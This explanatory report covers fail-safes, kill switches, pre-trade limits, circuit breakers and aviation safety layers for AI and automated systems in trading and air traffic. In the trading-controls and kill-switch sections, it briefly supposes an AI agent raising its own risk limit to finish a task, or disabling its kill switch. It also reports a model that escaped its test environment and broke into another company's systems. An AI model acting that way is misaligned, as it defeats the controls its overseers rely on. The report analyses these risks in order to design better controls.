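# Fail-safe mechanisms for AI in financial trading and air traffic: controls, regulation and evidence

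## What a fail-safe is and where AI is used in trading and air traffic

Software does most of the routine buying and selling on the world's large securities exchanges. It also flies airliners for most of each journey and forecasts the traffic that air traffic controllers will have to handle. Both industries therefore need ways to stop, limit or take over from software that goes wrong. The oldest idea of this kind is the fail-safe, a design in which a fault leads to a state that does no serious harm. In a train's air brake, for example, a burst hose lets the pressure out, and the loss of pressure applies the brakes.

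Both industries use AI, so far largely to advise people. Most of the documented failures and most of the safeguards involve conventional automation, meaning software whose rules people wrote by hand. Much of the case for fail-safes in AI is therefore inferred from these older systems.

### The terms

A trading algorithm that stops sending orders when it loses its price feed is fail-safe. So is an airspace planning tool that withdraws its recommendations when its weather data are out of date, provided the staff can still work without it. The safe state is the condition that such a design aims to reach and hold. For the algorithm, this means having no live orders in the market, and for an airliner, being parked at the gate.

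Some functions cannot simply shut down after a fault, so engineers build fail-operational systems that keep a reduced but sufficient function running. The most capable automatic landing systems can finish a landing in fog even if one of their duplicate channels fails in the last seconds of the approach. An exchange can similarly keep a second matching engine (the computer that pairs buyers with sellers) ready to take over if the first fails.

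An override is an action by a person or a higher-priority system that replaces the automated system's decision. A pilot overrides the autopilot by disconnecting it and flying by hand. A risk manager overrides an algorithm with a kill switch, which cancels open orders and blocks new ones. An override differs from human-in-the-loop control, where a person must approve each action before it takes effect. The difference matters most when the person is tired or distracted, because a system that needs approval waits for them, while a system with an override keeps acting until they intervene.

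A single fault can disable both a system and its backup, which is called a common-cause failure. If a trading firm runs its main and standby servers on the same operating system, one bad update can disable both. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) cited the faulty CrowdStrike security update of 2024 as a case where a patch itself caused the disruption, and urged authorities to expect trouble at many firms at once. A common-cause failure also occurred in US air traffic control on 13 November 2026, when a communications fault hit all 22 centres that handle high-altitude traffic, leaving no unaffected centre to take over a neighbour's aircraft.

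Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system will behave acceptably in its stated conditions of use. A trading firm's assurance might be test records from past and simulated markets, including days that triggered the algorithm's limits. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, has a formal safety evaluation that ends in a signed document describing the risks.

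### Stopping and continuing

A trading firm can usually stop. An aircraft in flight cannot, and most of the differences between the two sectors' safeguards follow from that.

Stopping a trading algorithm can leave the firm exposed to losses. Suppose the algorithm has just bought $50 million of shares and is about to sell index futures against them, so that a fall in the market would cost the firm little. If a kill switch stops it between the two steps, the firm has no live orders, which its engineers defined as the safe state, but it owns $50 million of unhedged shares. The firm has time to decide what to do, but a 2% fall would cost it $1 million, and somebody would have to sell the shares later under worse conditions. If many firms stop together, the market loses buyers and sellers just when others want to trade, so a safe state for one firm can harm the market.

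The events of 13 November illustrate the aviation side of the contrast. Financial Express' *US FAA ground stop* reports that the trouble began at 3.36 pm Eastern time, when overloaded switches and routers started to pass inconsistent data to the control centres. About 18 minutes later the FAA ordered a nationwide ground stop. AVweb's *Nationwide Ground Stop Amid ATC Communications Problems* reported that every departure had to wait, while aircraft already in the air could continue and land. Flightradar24, a flight-tracking service, counted roughly 4,000 airborne aircraft bound for American airports at that moment, according to The Ritz Herald's *FAA Issues Rare Nationwide Ground Stop After Air Traffic Control Communications Outage*.

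The order worked as a fail-safe for the aircraft at the gates, but it led to nearly 10,000 cancelled flights by late evening. It could not protect the 4,000 already in the air, which controllers had to land using the same equipment that had prompted the order. They were able to do so because the service kept running in a degraded state. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said controllers never completely lost radar or communications.

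A fail-safe's speed matters as much as its ability to stop a system. The fastest trading systems react to a price change within microseconds, or millionths of a second. An algorithm that sends one order every 100 microseconds will send 50,000 orders in the five seconds a supervisor might need to notice a fault and reach the off switch. At that pace, only an automatic pre-trade control, which blocks a bad order before it reaches the market, can prevent harm. People take seconds or minutes to act, so they mostly end incidents that have already begun.

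Aviation allows a little more time to respond than trading does. An airliner's collision avoidance system gives its pilots a resolution advisory, a command to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, and the pilots should begin to respond within about five seconds. Controllers work over seconds and minutes. Traffic managers, who plan flows of flights rather than steer individual ones, look hours ahead. The FAA has assigned its new AI system to this longer-range planning. In E&E News' *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence*, two of the project's vendors said that human controllers would continue to make second-by-second decisions.

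### AI in trading

People use the phrase "AI trading" for programs that have little in common. A pension fund that wants to sell 500,000 shares without pushing the price down may use a fixed-rule algorithm that sells the same number of shares every minute and pauses if the price drops by 1%. Anyone with the code can read its rules.

A model trained on past orders can replace the equal slices. It predicts how far each sale will move the price and sizes the next one accordingly. The algorithm then has a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. A dealer can also train a model on past trades and let it propose a quote for a bond that nobody has traded today. Hand-written rules such as the 1% pause can still apply, whatever the model predicts.

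An AI agent carries out a chain of actions without a person approving each step. Asked to reduce a fund's exposure to oil, it might read the news, pick the instruments, work out a strategy and place the orders. Breeden said that trading firms were so far giving autonomous AI mainly low-risk operational work, research for example, but that this "could change quickly".

Her evidence was FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a practitioners' review from the Financial Markets Standards Board, a private body that market participants lead. In announcing the review, FMSB put the use of more advanced AI in wholesale markets at "a relatively early stage". The central banker and the industry body agree, then, but they are really one source, and it is the industry's description of itself. That does not make it wrong. It does mean that a firm with an agent quietly placing orders would have had little reason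 to volunteer the fact. (Surveys give adoption figures, with weaknesses of their own.)

The same review also suggests that the controls are unsettled. David Shelton of Bank of America, who chaired the working group behind it, said in The Full FX's *AI in Markets* that he hoped firms would use their existing risk frameworks "while recognising their limits". He added that the group intended to work towards specific guidance on trading controls for AI models. *AI in Capital Markets*, from the Dutch markets regulator AFM, lists self-learning trading algorithms and agents in high-speed markets among potential risks, rather than recorded incidents.

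### SMART, the FAA's planning system

The most prominent use of AI in American airspace is Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). The FAA began limited operations on 21 September 2026 with flights at three airports around Washington: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. SMART is funded through a 12-year, $875 million contract with Air Space Intelligence, a Boston software company. News reports usually give the full amount as SMART's price, but ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* explains that the contract also pays for a second platform, the new data backbone of the FAA's national command centre.

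SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, and predicts where demand will exceed what the airspace or an airport can take. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, says the system identifies "potential conflicts", which are clashes in the plan such as too many flights due in one place at one time. The agency hopes to resolve them before take-off. In April, Duffy had told CBS News, in *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*, that planners would see a bottleneck 45 days out and move a few flights by five or ten minutes. Shepardson reported in *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* that the FAA would start by using SMART to reschedule flights cancelled because of bad weather.

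According to *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026), specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre forwards them to the facilities concerned, where local managers decide whether to act. The controllers who talk to pilots and keep aircraft apart are not involved in this process, and they remain responsible for separation. NASA's *Multi-Center Traffic Management Advisor* describes an earlier computer decision-support tool that helped traffic managers plan arrivals into busy airports.

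Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that "the machine never makes a decision", and he compared the tool to a chess aid that sees four or five moves ahead. Duffy has called it "dumb AI". The controllers' union said in WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and so could not comment on its effect on members. Dave Riley, a retired controller, thought the tool was a step in the right direction but would do little about the shortage of controllers.

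The sharpest criticism has come from Democrats in Congress. On 9 October more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026). They had seen no safety evaluation and had heard that some front-line staff learned of the launch days beforehand or not at all. They asked which AI models SMART uses, how it performs in severe weather or with degraded data, and whether staff could override a recommendation after local leaders had accepted it. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports that another group worried the system might "hallucinate safety-critical information". That concern applies more to a program that generates text than to the forecasting tool described in the FAA's fact sheet, but it is hard to dismiss without knowing which models SMART uses.

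On 10 November the FAA extended SMART to the airspace of all 22 centres. By its count, SMART had contributed to 180 reroutes, each of which cut a flight's time by 10 minutes and its fuel use by almost 80 gallons on average. That amounts to 30 hours of flying time over some 50 days, from fewer than four flights a day. These are the agency's own figures for efficiency, so they provide little evidence for or against the system's safety. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) notes that the announcement left the questions about testing and training unanswered. The ground stop followed three days later. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA ruled out SMART as a contributor because the platform does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

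MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* covers a House hearing on 1 December. Lawmakers had already complained that the expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation. When asked for the benchmarks that showed SMART was ready, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford named none, but pointed to a safety officer on the project and the tool's separation from controllers' systems.

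Buckendorf and Bedford are talking about authority, or what the system can do, and they seem to be right, on the published description, that a bad forecast cannot steer an aircraft. The lawmakers are raising a partly different question, assurance, or whether the system has been shown to be safe, and there is little public evidence on that. A bad forecast could still send too many flights into one piece of airspace and add to the workload of controllers there, unless a manager noticed and refused. The October letter cites research on automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated advice, particularly under heavy workload. If tired managers accept nearly all the advice they get, their right to refuse it gives less protection than it appears to.

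### What a learned component changes

With a hand-written rule, an engineer can start from a requirement ("never send an order more than 2% from the last price"), find the lines of code that carry it out, and test them. A trained model has no such lines because its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody wrote down what it should do in each case. Testers can check its results in many situations, but these are only a sample of the ones it could face.

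The quality of the sample depends on the data. A model trained on calm markets or ordinary summer storms has to extrapolate when conditions are different, and it may do so without any outward sign of trouble. Retraining can also change the model's behavior while the surrounding code stays the same, so earlier tests may no longer describe the system. These problems make the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which designers have shown a system to work, more important and harder to define.

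Firms that build on the same model, or train on much the same data, may also find that their systems make the same mistake at the same moment. Breeden worries that agents could amplify volatility in a market already under stress by responding alike to the same trigger. The problem can also arise inside a single firm, when the backup model was trained on the same data as the main one and fails on the same day. This is a common-cause failure even though no part has broken.

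## Trading controls and the rules that require them

An order from a trading algorithm passes through automatic checks at the firm that sends it and again at the exchange that receives it. If prices still move too far, the exchange pauses trading. American and European regulators wrote most of these checks into law in the 2010s without mentioning AI. The checks apply to an order whatever produced it, so a $500,000 limit blocks a $10 million order whether it comes from a neural network or a human trader.

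### The firm's own checks

Suppose a fund wants to buy 200,000 shares of a stock trading at $50, for a total of $10 million. Its trading firm gives the order to an execution algorithm, which should split this parent order into 200 child orders of 1,000 shares each so that the buying does not push up the price. The limits in this example are invented, but the law requires limits of these types.

In the EU, Article 17 of the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and stop their systems from contributing to a disorderly market. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6, sets out the details. Its Article 15 lists the pre-trade controls that a firm must apply to every financial instrument, but firms set the limits themselves. A price collar blocks orders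 priced too far from a reference price, and maximum order values and volumes block orders that are too large. A message limit caps the number of order submissions, changes and cancellations that a firm can send.

Suppose the algorithm fails to split the parent order and sends all 200,000 shares at once, at $50.10. A collar that allows 3% either side of the last price lets the order through, since $50.10 is 0.2% away. The firm's maximum order value of $500,000 then blocks it. An order for 1,000 shares at $400 would be worth $400,000, which is within the value limit, but the collar would block it.

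The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes between soft and hard blocks on orders. A soft block is a warning at a lower threshold, which the trader can dismiss, ideally only after re-entering the order's details. A trader cannot lift a hard block without a review involving the risk and compliance departments, and may not split the order to avoid the block. Under RTS 6, a firm can make a temporary exception for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances if risk managers verify it and a designated individual authorises it.

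### Small orders that add up

Limits on single orders offer little protection against an algorithm that repeats itself. Suppose the algorithm now splits the order correctly but fails to record its own purchases. Each child order costs about $50,000, a tenth of the maximum, at a price well inside the collar. At 20 orders a second, the algorithm stays below a message limit of 100 a second. After ten seconds it has bought the 200,000 shares the fund wanted, but it keeps buying. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost about $460 million to a broadly similar loop in 2012.

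ESMA expects firms to apply limits to the parent order as well as to child orders, and to check the running total of automated child orders against the parent order to catch loops. Such a check would reject the 201st order. RTS 6 requires a throttle that counts how many times a strategy has executed and disables the system after a set number, until a designated employee turns it back on. If both checks are missing or badly set, the firm depends on somebody reacting to an alert.

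| What stops the algorithm | Time since first order | Shares bought | Unwanted shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total checked against the parent order | 10 seconds | 200,000 | None |
| Throttle set at 500 executions | 25 seconds | 500,000 | 300,000 ($15 million) |
| Alert 5 seconds after the total is exceeded, then a person who takes 30 seconds | 45 seconds | 900,000 | 700,000 ($35 million) |

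The table assumes that every order fills at $50, but in practice the buying would raise the price. If the collar follows the last traded price, the algorithm can push the share price up 1% at a time without ever sending an order 3% away from the last trade. After ten such steps, the price is 10.5% higher. RTS 6 therefore requires collars to work over a specified period as well as order by order.

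### Alerts and the kill switch

Under Article 16 of RTS 6, a firm must monitor its algorithms in real time and generate alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that does not answer to that trader must do this monitoring. ESMA adds that the head of the trading desk does not count as independent, and neither does an IT department without the authority to challenge a trader.

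The firm must also compare its own trading logs with the records of exchanges, brokers and clearing houses, in real time if they supply real-time data. This is a good defence against the loop in the example, because the algorithm's log shows too few purchases while the exchange's records show hundreds of thousands of shares. The mismatch reveals the fault even though each order looks normal.

Article 12 requires every firm to have a kill switch, so that somebody who decides to intervene can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the venues it uses. The firm must therefore know which algorithm, trader, desk or client is behind each order. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) allows firms to combine switches and procedures instead of having a single button for everything, provided that a single decision can withdraw all orders or any subset of them.

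A firm may want to cancel only some of its orders, so that it can stop one faulty algorithm while another keeps hedging the firm's positions. But cancelling orders does not undo trades, and in the slowest case above the firm is left with 700,000 unwanted shares.

The business continuity rules in RTS 6 require firms to have a policy for using the kill switch, other ways to manage outstanding orders and positions, and a method of shutting down that does not itself create disorderly trading. In practice, a firm's safe state therefore has to include a plan for its positions as well as an empty order book.

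### Who controls the limits

Many algorithms belong to clients who reach the exchange through a broker's connection. Some American brokers used to let clients send orders to the exchange under the broker's identity without checking the orders first, a practice known as naked access. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended it in November 2010 with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule.

Under the rule, a broker must block orders that would take a client over a pre-set credit threshold, or the broker itself over a credit or capital threshold. It must also reject orders that exceed price or size limits or that look like duplicates, and its surveillance staff must receive trade reports immediately. The rule does not mention a kill switch by name. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

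The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". As an exception, it can assign certain regulatory checks by written contract to a client that is itself a registered broker-dealer and knows the final customer better. The financial limits always stay with the broker.

The EU has a similar requirement. Under Article 20 of RTS 6, a client's orders must pass through the access provider's controls, which must be separate from any that the client runs. The provider may buy those controls from another company or use the exchange's, but only the provider may set or change the limits.

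One reason for exclusive control is that a client whose strategy keeps hitting a limit will want a higher one, while the broker bears the loss if the client cannot pay. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent, although neither rule was written with agents in mind. An agent that has to complete a purchase and can edit the firm's configuration files might raise its own limit because that is the quickest way to finish the task.

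The case of a client's agent is clear enough, because a broker that allowed this would have given up exclusive control. A broker's own agent is a harder case, because the broker could argue that software it owns is by definition under its control. That argument would satisfy the rule's wording but defeat its purpose, and the text does not settle the question.

### The exchange's limits and halts

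The exchange also checks orders that pass the firm's and the broker's controls. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), known as RTS 7, requires exchanges to run their own price collars, maximum values and maximum volumes, and to limit how many orders each member can send per second. Much of this repeats the firm's own checks, which is useful because a bug in the firm's software will not usually affect the exchange's.

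The exchange also needs a kill switch that can cancel a member's orders on request if the member is technically unable to delete them, including when a fault has disabled the member's own switch. The exchange must also be able to cancel orders when the book contains erroneous duplicates or after a suspension. For larger disturbances, RTS 7 requires mechanisms that can automatically halt or constrain trading at any time during trading hours, and procedures for staff to override the mechanisms' settings.

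The crash of 6 May 2010 strongly influenced the American rules on trading halts. Share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down about 9% at its lowest point. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because it required a 10% fall in the Dow. Within weeks, the SEC approved trading pauses for single stocks, and in 2012 it approved their replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down.

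Limit Up-Limit Down sets a moving price band for each stock, centred on its average price over the previous five minutes. The band is normally 5% either side for large companies' shares priced above $3, and 10% for most other shares above $3. Shares priced at $3 or less have wider bands. Exchanges must prevent trades outside the band. If the best bid reaches the upper limit, or the best offer reaches the lower one, and the market does not move back within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading for five minutes.

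For the $50 share in the example, the band runs from $47.50 to $52.50. If the looping algorithm pushes the best bid to $52.50 and keeps it there, trading in the share pauses, even if every check at the firm has failed. A slower fault could avoid triggering a pause. A share that climbs steadily by 4% every five minutes gains 60% in an hour but stays inside the band, because the average rises with it.

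The final American control covers the whole market and is triggered only by falls. All share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies from 3:25 pm onwards. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. These thresholds don't protect against a fault in one stock. If a company makes up 1% of the index, a 5% fall in its shares lowers the index by only 0.05%.

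Each European exchange sets its own circuit-breaker thresholds, and when an important venue for a stock halts trading, national authorities decide whether other venues should do the same. After the energy crisis of 2022, EU legislators revised Article 48(5) of MiFID II so that exchanges must be able to halt trading in "emergency situations" as well as after sharp price movements. Exchanges must also disclose more about their halts, and authorities can intervene if an exchange fails to act in a disorderly market.

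ESMA's *Final Report on SI notification, volume cap and circuit breakers* (2025) contains draft rules to put the revision into practice. Exchanges would generally need both dynamic and static circuit breakers. A dynamic breaker compares the price with a recent reference, much as the American bands do. A static breaker uses a reference that stays fixed for longer, such as the price at the last auction, so it would catch the share that climbs 4% every five minutes. An exchange could use just one kind if it showed its regulator that one was enough.

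ESMA sent the draft to the Commission in April 2025. A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation on volume cap and transparency calculations published in OJ* (2026) reports that another part of the package, on a trading-volume cap, has become law. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the 2017 rules for exchanges as in force.

The revised directive allows trading halts in any emergency, but the draft still defines a circuit breaker as a response to "a significant price movement". An exchange that learned of malfunctioning AI agents before prices moved would therefore have a legal basis for halting trading, but no detailed rules for when or how to do it.

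### How the rules treat AI

ESMA published its briefing in February 2026, after a supervisory exercise prompted by the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, which began with a mistaken order at Citigroup. The briefing is not binding, but the law firm CMS advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect (*ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*). Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 deals specifically with AI, so ESMA bases the briefing on duties that firms already have.

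ESMA lists retraining or modifying a machine-learning component among the changes that should lead a firm to consider new tests. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up. If weekly retraining raises an algorithm's typical order size by 2% each time, no single update looks important, but after a year the orders are 2.8 times as large. A firm that compares each version only with the previous one would miss the cumulative increase.

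ESMA also wants firms' pre-trade limits to account for the full range of signals a trading algorithm could receive, because some of those signals may come from AI. It observes that some market participants use reinforcement learning, neural networks and generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often without human intervention. An ordinary-looking execution algorithm may therefore be acting on the output of a much less predictable model. This is consistent with the industry's account that AI agents are rare in live trading, because the AI models here propose trades but do not place them.

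Under RTS 6, compliance staff need "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's algorithms operate. In its briefing, ESMA infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. A general understanding might mean knowing what data a model uses and what limits apply to it, which most firms could manage. It might instead mean being able to explain why a neural network sold a particular share at a particular time, which many firms could not do. ESMA does not specify which of these would satisfy a supervisor.

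ESMA is clear that a firm cannot avoid the rules by having a trader approve each order, because a computer still chose the price, timing or quantity. An AI tool that only points out an opportunity does not count as algorithmic trading, as long as the execution is not algorithmic either. A firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent, which presumably rules out arrangements where only the AI vendor can switch off a trading agent.

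The EU's AI Act adds little to these rules. ESMA notes that the Act does not currently treat AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban. The reason seems to be that the Act's list of high-risk uses is meant to address threats to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The financial uses on the list are credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, where systems assess individuals. A trading algorithm can hurt people by disrupting a market, but it does not assess them individually.

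The list is reviewed every year, so this could change, but probably only through new legislation, because the Commission can add uses on its own only within the areas the list already covers. If a trading system deals directly with the public, for instance through a chatbot, the Act's transparency duties may apply.

### Proposals to halt AI agents

Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor, argued in June 2026 that controls inside each firm might not be enough. She said that financial rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve everything an agent does is unlikely to be realistic. In her view, regulators need to ask both whether each firm can manage its own models and whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what agents do.

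She raised three possible defences for researchers to explore. Markets might already be resilient enough to cope with agents. Designers might be able to build public policy goals into the agents' objectives. Or markets might need guardrails, modelled on today's circuit breakers and kill switches, that could restrict or halt trading across the whole market if "faulty AI models" caused a collapse. The Bank is studying herding among simulated agents with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements.

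Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* makes the idea sound further advanced than it was. Breeden asked whether such guardrails were needed but did not propose a trigger, a design or a timetable. The article also reports that in January, MPs on the Treasury Committee had accused the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority of a "wait-and-see approach" to AI that exposed the public to potential serious harm. In April the two regulators agreed to take steps in response.

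International work is at a similarly early stage. On 10 June, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks and regulators from the largest economies, began consulting on sound practices for responsible AI adoption. Breeden cited it as an example of the cooperation she wanted. A week later, G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies.

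American legislators have proposed controls on AI models themselves. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, under which companies that develop the most powerful AI systems would have to be able to shut them down. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had escaped its test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. A Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button".

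A trading firm's kill switch cancels that firm's orders and leaves its competitors running, whereas a shutdown of this kind could affect several firms together. If a developer halts a model that six of the ten main dealers in a bond rely on, all six may stop quoting prices at once, which would be a common-cause failure. Trading firms would therefore need a fallback that does not depend on the same model. The bill may still be justified, since its sponsors are concerned with much larger dangers than a disorderly bond market.

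Practitioners told IT Brew of other objections: it is unclear whether the software vendor or the customer should control the switch, and an agent that can escape its limits might also disable it. Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors AI agents, called a universal switch "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet globally.

AI agents are easier to control in trading than on the open internet, because they can buy shares on an exchange only through a member firm's connection, which the exchange can close. ESMA's position on suppliers also partly answers the question of who has authority over an algorithm, because it requires the trading firm to be able to stop the algorithm itself. The practitioners suggest giving each agent its own identity and narrow permissions, and routing its actions through a gateway that monitors for unusual behaviour.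 Brokers already use similar controls.

They also recommend credentials that expire after a set time. This is a fail-safe in the strict sense, since the agent loses access if nobody acts. Exchanges have a comparable feature called cancel on disconnect, which withdraws a member's orders when the member's connection drops.

### Detecting faulty agents

Any guardrail of the kind Breeden described needs a trigger, and choosing one is hard. Existing circuit breakers use prices, which everyone can see. Anyone can calculate whether a price has fallen 7% without knowing why it fell.

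"Faulty AI models" are much harder to identify from outside. Suppose agents at 40 firms sell shares in the same bank within two seconds of a headline about its losses. Their orders look the same whether the headline is true or fake. A halt prevents real damage if the headline is fake, but if it is true, the agents are doing what well-informed traders would do, and a halt delays an accurate price.

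When faults are rare, mistaken halts could easily outnumber justified ones. In a hypothetical example, a market has 1,000 bursts of similar trading a year, and faulty agents cause two of them. A detector that catches 95% of the faulty bursts and misclassifies 1% of the others would order about ten mistaken halts and two justified ones a year.

The exchange would also need to know which AI model each algorithm depends on. MiFID II requires members to flag algorithmic orders and identify the algorithm responsible, so an exchange can distinguish one firm's algorithms from another's, but the flags do not identify the underlying model. Two firms whose agents run on the same model would therefore appear unrelated, and this shared dependence is what worries Breeden. Regulators could require a flag for the model, but firms would have to update it whenever they changed supplier or version.

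Some of today's controls already respond to behaviour, so the idea may be workable. RTS 7 requires exchanges to monitor orders individually and in aggregate, watch for concentrated flows and limit message rates. Exchanges can also cancel erroneous duplicate orders before any price has moved. These measures work because the faults are simple. For example, an exchange can recognise a duplicate without knowing anything about the strategy behind it.

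A narrower response would also reduce the harm from mistakes, because slowing one firm's orders for a minute does far less harm than closing a market. An exchange could start by slowing a firm's orders when it detects suspicious behaviour, and continue to base full halts on prices. This would probably contain a single runaway agent, but it would do less about 40 agents that each behave normally and together sell too much.

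### Fixed limits and named people

Existing rules push firms towards a design in which a machine-learning model proposes an order and separate, simpler code checks it before it is sent to the market. An engineer can test a $500,000 limit without understanding the model, and retraining the model does not change the limit. ESMA recommends hard-coding the limits where possible.

The same briefing describes it as good practice, where feasible, to update limits during the day to reflect market conditions and the effect of the firm's own orders. This makes sense because a collar that suits a quiet morning can block legitimate orders in a volatile afternoon. But an adaptive limit is less independent of the trading it is supposed to check. If the firm recalculates its collar from the same faulty data that caused its trading model's error, the collar may widen when it should stay narrow. A fixed outer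 limit that the automatic updates cannot exceed would reduce this risk.

The rules also require designated people to make certain decisions. Under RTS 6, someone designated by senior management must authorise a new algorithm or a substantial update, and a designated employee must re-enable a system after a throttle has disabled it. Nobody has to approve individual orders, so this is not human-in-the-loop control. Breeden says such approval is unrealistic for AI agents, but trading rules abandoned it long ago for ordinary algorithms. An agent that picks its own instruments and strategy can do a wider range of things once authorised than an execution algorithm, which buys or sells the shares it is given, so the person who authorises the agent knows much less about what it will do.

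Fixed limits also do not test whether a trade makes sense. If an agent misreads a news story and sells the wrong company's shares in small orders at market prices, it will pass every check until it reaches the firm's risk limit, which caps the loss but does not prevent the mistake. The cap also does little to restrain combined selling by many firms. If 50 firms each allow their agents to sell $20 million of the same stock, and all the agents react alike, they can sell $1 billion without any firm breaking a rule. The only remaining automatic defence is a trading halt, which begins after the price has already moved.

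## Aircraft and air traffic fallbacks and the rules that govern them

An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so aviation relies on layers of protection that take over from one another during flight. Aviation regulators also approve equipment in advance, in far more detail than financial regulators do. They wrote their approval rules for conventional software and are now trying to extend them to machine-learning components.

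### The layers that keep aircraft apart

Traffic managers act first, hours before two aircraft could come close to each other. If 50 flights are due in an hour in airspace whose controllers can handle 40, the traffic managers hold ten on the ground or reroute them. Controllers then keep the airborne flights apart. In high-altitude airspace, the separation is usually at least five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

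| Layer | Typical time before a collision | Who decides | What takes priority over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow planning | Hours | Traffic managers | The controller, once the flight is airborne |
| Air traffic control | Minutes | The controller | A resolution advisory, or a pilot in an emergency |
| Ground conflict alert | Up to about two minutes | The controller | It is only a warning |
| Resolution advisory | 15 to 35 seconds | The pilots, who must normally obey | Stall, wind shear and ground warnings |
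| Looking out of the window | Seconds | The pilots | Nothing |

A ground conflict alert comes from software at the control centre that projects radar tracks forward and warns the controller if two aircraft will pass too close. Pilots do not receive the warning, so it protects them only if the controller acts on it.

The next layer, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), works without the controller and is mandatory on large airliners. It interrogates nearby aircraft's transponders, the radios that report identity and altitude, about once a second. It estimates the time until the aircraft are closest by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so a resolution advisory issued 35 seconds ahead comes when they are about nine miles apart.

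If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate by data link to have one aircraft climb and the other descend. A crew that responds after five seconds and climbs at the standard 1,500 feet a minute gains about 700 feet before the aircraft pass, and the other crew's descent doubles the gap. A crew that takes 15 seconds to respond gains only about 460 feet. On some Airbus models the autopilot flies the manoeuvre, and the pilot can disconnect it.

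Under international rules, pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if the controller has just ordered the opposite. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not instruct that aircraft to manoeuvre until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

TCAS takes priority over the controller partly because it is faster. A long-range radar may update only every ten or twelve seconds, and the controller then has to notice the conflict, choose a remedy and read it out on a shared frequency. The more important reason is coordination between the two crews. Suppose TCAS commands aircraft A to climb and aircraft B to descend, while the controller, who usually cannot see those commands, tells A to descend. If A's crew obeys the controller and B's crew obeys TCAS, both aircraft descend towards the same point, as two did over Überlingen in Germany in 2002. A fixed order of priority prevents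 this, even when the controller's plan is just as good, because each crew knows what the other will do.

Ground warnings take priority over TCAS advisories because, unlike the ground, another aircraft can move out of the way. TCAS stops issuing resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, and it cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. A transponder that reports the wrong altitude is worse because it sends that error to both the controller's display and the other aircraft's TCAS. The two layers are independent in most respects, but this common-cause failure can defeat both.

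The layers in service consist almost entirely of people and conventional software, but most of them could come to include learned components. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, lists flow management, conflict detection and resolution, and collision avoidance for drones among the possible uses. If a learned tool proposed a bad turn to a controller, TCAS could still prevent a collision. But TCAS is the last automatic barrier, so a tool that often made it necessary would be dangerous even if no aircraft collided.

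### When a control centre loses a system

When a control centre loses a system, its staff usually start by reducing traffic. Departing flights wait at the gate, and neighbouring centres slow or reroute flights approaching the boundary. These measures take time to work. If a flight needs 40 minutes to cross the centre's airspace, controllers may still be handling traffic 40 minutes after the last aircraft enters.

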